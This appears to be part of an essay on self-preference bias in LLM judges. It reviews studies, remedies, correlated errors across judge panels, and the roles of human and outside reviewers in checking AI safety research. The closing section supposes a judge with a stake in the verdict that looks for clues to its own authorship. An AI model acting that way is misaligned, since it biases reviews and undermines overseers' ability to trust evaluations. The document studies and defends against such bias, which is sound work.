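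Yang and colleagues instead changed the form of the question. The judge chooses between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decides the verdict. A familiar style should sway five specific comparisons less easily than one overall impression. Across four strongly biased models, the method reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still identify clearly better answers. Much of that average comes from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. The other three improved by less than a fifth on average. The method also uses more computation, and the study did not separate favouritism towards a model's family from favouritism towards the model itself.

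An evaluator could also adjust the scores after judging. Regressions like the one by Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate the bonus a judge gives its own work, which the evaluator could subtract. The evaluator would need a separate estimate for each judge, because some judges mark their own work down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested, so subtracting a standard bonus from its scores for its own work would have made them less fair. Yang and colleagues also advise repeating the measurement, because a judge's behaviour can change with each new version.

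Measuring the bias can be cheap if other models do the marking. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models mark 2,000 answers, and estimate that human marking would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. But a correction based on these marks would reflect the two models' preferences. Even a perfect correction makes only the comparison between authors fair. It takes the same amount off a sound paper and a flawed one, so it can't reveal the flaw.

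### A reviewer from another family

Song tested whether a second model finds errors that the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work, including program modules and tutorials, and each contained five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors with the same number of calls.

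The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the author model reviewing its own work. Song's planted errors may also make self-review look better than it is, because they weren't necessarily errors the author model tends to overlook.

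The correlation between two models' errors gives a more direct measure of independence. If the author and the reviewer each miss a share m of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that gets through = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.30, the 24% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studies product-data labelling for online shops, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With those values, 20% of serious errors would get past a reviewer from the author's family, 16% past one from another family, and 9% past one whose errors were uncorrelated with the author's. Labelling errors differ from missed flaws in research, but the calculation suggests that changing family may remove only part of the problem.

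Among the strongest models, choosing a judge from a different model family may not help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers in pairs with a known winner. Errors correlated at 0.42 on average between leading judges from different companies, and at 0.40 between Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Faulty labels in the data may again explain some of these shared mistakes.

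By contrast, the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Similar ability may therefore matter as much as a shared developer. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Judges from different families can also share preferences. Ansari and colleagues used judges from four developers, which on average ranked an answer 1.31 places higher out of eight if it was twice as long. Longer answers may be more complete, but if some of this preference is bias, choosing a judge from a different developer would not remove it.

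### Panels of judges

A panel dilutes one judge's favouritism because each judge has only one vote. In the rubric study, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4.2 and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. The vote made no clear difference on instruction-following, where the bias was already smaller. Some favouritism remained because the judges made the same mistakes. On items that every model had failed, the judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would predict, which can only mean that they wrongly passed the same ones.

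Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel adds to accuracy. Statisticians estimate how many independent votes a panel of n judges is worth from the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at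 most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were still worth only about two independent votes on similar tasks. It improved a panel by replacing some of the most accurate judges with weaker ones, because the strong judges kept making the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which raised the panel's worth from 1.9 votes to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok voting alone reached 93.3%, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate.

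Ignoring the errors that judges share also leads to false confidence. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether ten judges showed one side to be better. In up to 28% of the samples, the difference was significant only if they counted every vote as separate evidence. If an AI laboratory reports that ten judges preferred its new method, its evidence may be much weaker than ten independent judges would provide.

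### Checks that need no opinion of quality

Some checks avoid these problems because they don't require anyone to judge the quality of the work. A program passes or fails a test regardless of who wrote it. Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a formal proof mechanically, so a familiar style doesn't affect the result. Replication checks whether a result holds when the experiment is repeated. The system in the *LLM-REVal* simulation had only predicted the results in its papers, and trying to run the experiments would have revealed this.

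Running tests usually takes little compute, while repeating a large training run can take as much as the original. Formalising a proof takes extra effort, although models can do some of it. Each check also covers only what someone has chosen to check. If the author model writes its own tests, it will probably leave out the cases it failed to consider when writing the program. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions express what the author meant. Replication can reproduce a measurement that does not support the paper's conclusion.

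### Conceptual alignment research

Much alignment research depends on questions that these checks leave open. Suppose a paper argues that a training method will keep a model honest even when the model knows much more than its supervisors. A reviewer can rerun the experiments on today's models and check any theorems. But the reviewer must use judgement to decide whether the paper's definition of honesty covers the deceptions that matter, and whether the results will hold for much more capable models. Neither question has a known answer, and by the time events settle them, it may be too late for the answers to be useful.

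Remedies for favouritism are also harder to verify here. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify mistakes that judges share. Planted flaws could serve as such examples, but researchers can only plant kinds of flaw they already know about, so the test would not include errors that the whole field, people and models alike, overlooks.

Human reviewers can help because their errors are less similar to those of models. Kohli applied the effective-vote measure to human annotators on the sentence task and got 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 for the models. The answer key was a majority vote of 100 people, which may inflate the human figure. There is also some evidence that people look for different things than models do. Song cites a study by Shin and colleagues in which AI reviews of research papers focused too much on technical validity and paid less attention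 to novelty than human experts did.

A human reviewer can miss many errors and still be useful. In the example, 24% of serious errors get past a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots. Adding a person who misses half of all errors, independently of both models, would reduce this to 12%, while adding another copy of the same model might barely reduce it. This advantage depends on the person reading the work itself, because a human reviewer who relies on an AI summary may miss the same errors as the model.

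Sending people only the cases on which AI reviewers disagree saves scarce expert time, but it misses the errors that all the reviewers share. In Kohli's data, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they were all wrong. It would be safer to have people also check a random sample of the work that every AI reviewer approved.

Outside reviewers do not share the developer's reasons for wanting a favourable answer. An AI company that uses its own model to assess its safety research chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides what to publish. Using another company's model addresses favouritism within the model family, but the developer still writes the instructions and decides what to publish. An outside organisation that chose the reviewer, wrote the questions and could publish the answers would also address the developer's control over the review.

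### If the bias came from a real stake

Some of these remedies depend on why the judge favours its own work. If the cause is a label or a familiar style, the evaluator should hide the label, change the wording or use another judge. In that case, hiding from the judge what its verdict will decide would make no difference.

If the judge had a stake in the outcome, hiding who wrote each output would help only while the judge didn't recognize its own work, and it would have a reason to look for clues. The evaluator would also need to keep the consequences of the verdict from influencing the judge, for example by not mentioning what the scores are for or by choosing a judge that the verdict can't affect.

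Current evidence suggests that self-preference comes more from style, labels and shared mistakes than from the judge's stake in the outcome. Leaving consequences out of the prompt is still sensible because it takes no extra work, and Gupta and colleagues found that mentioning them can make judges more lenient even when the consequences fall on another model. This won't always work, because a model that reviews its developer's safety assessment can easily infer that a bad verdict might delay a release. A model from a company with nothing to gain from the release would be a better choice.
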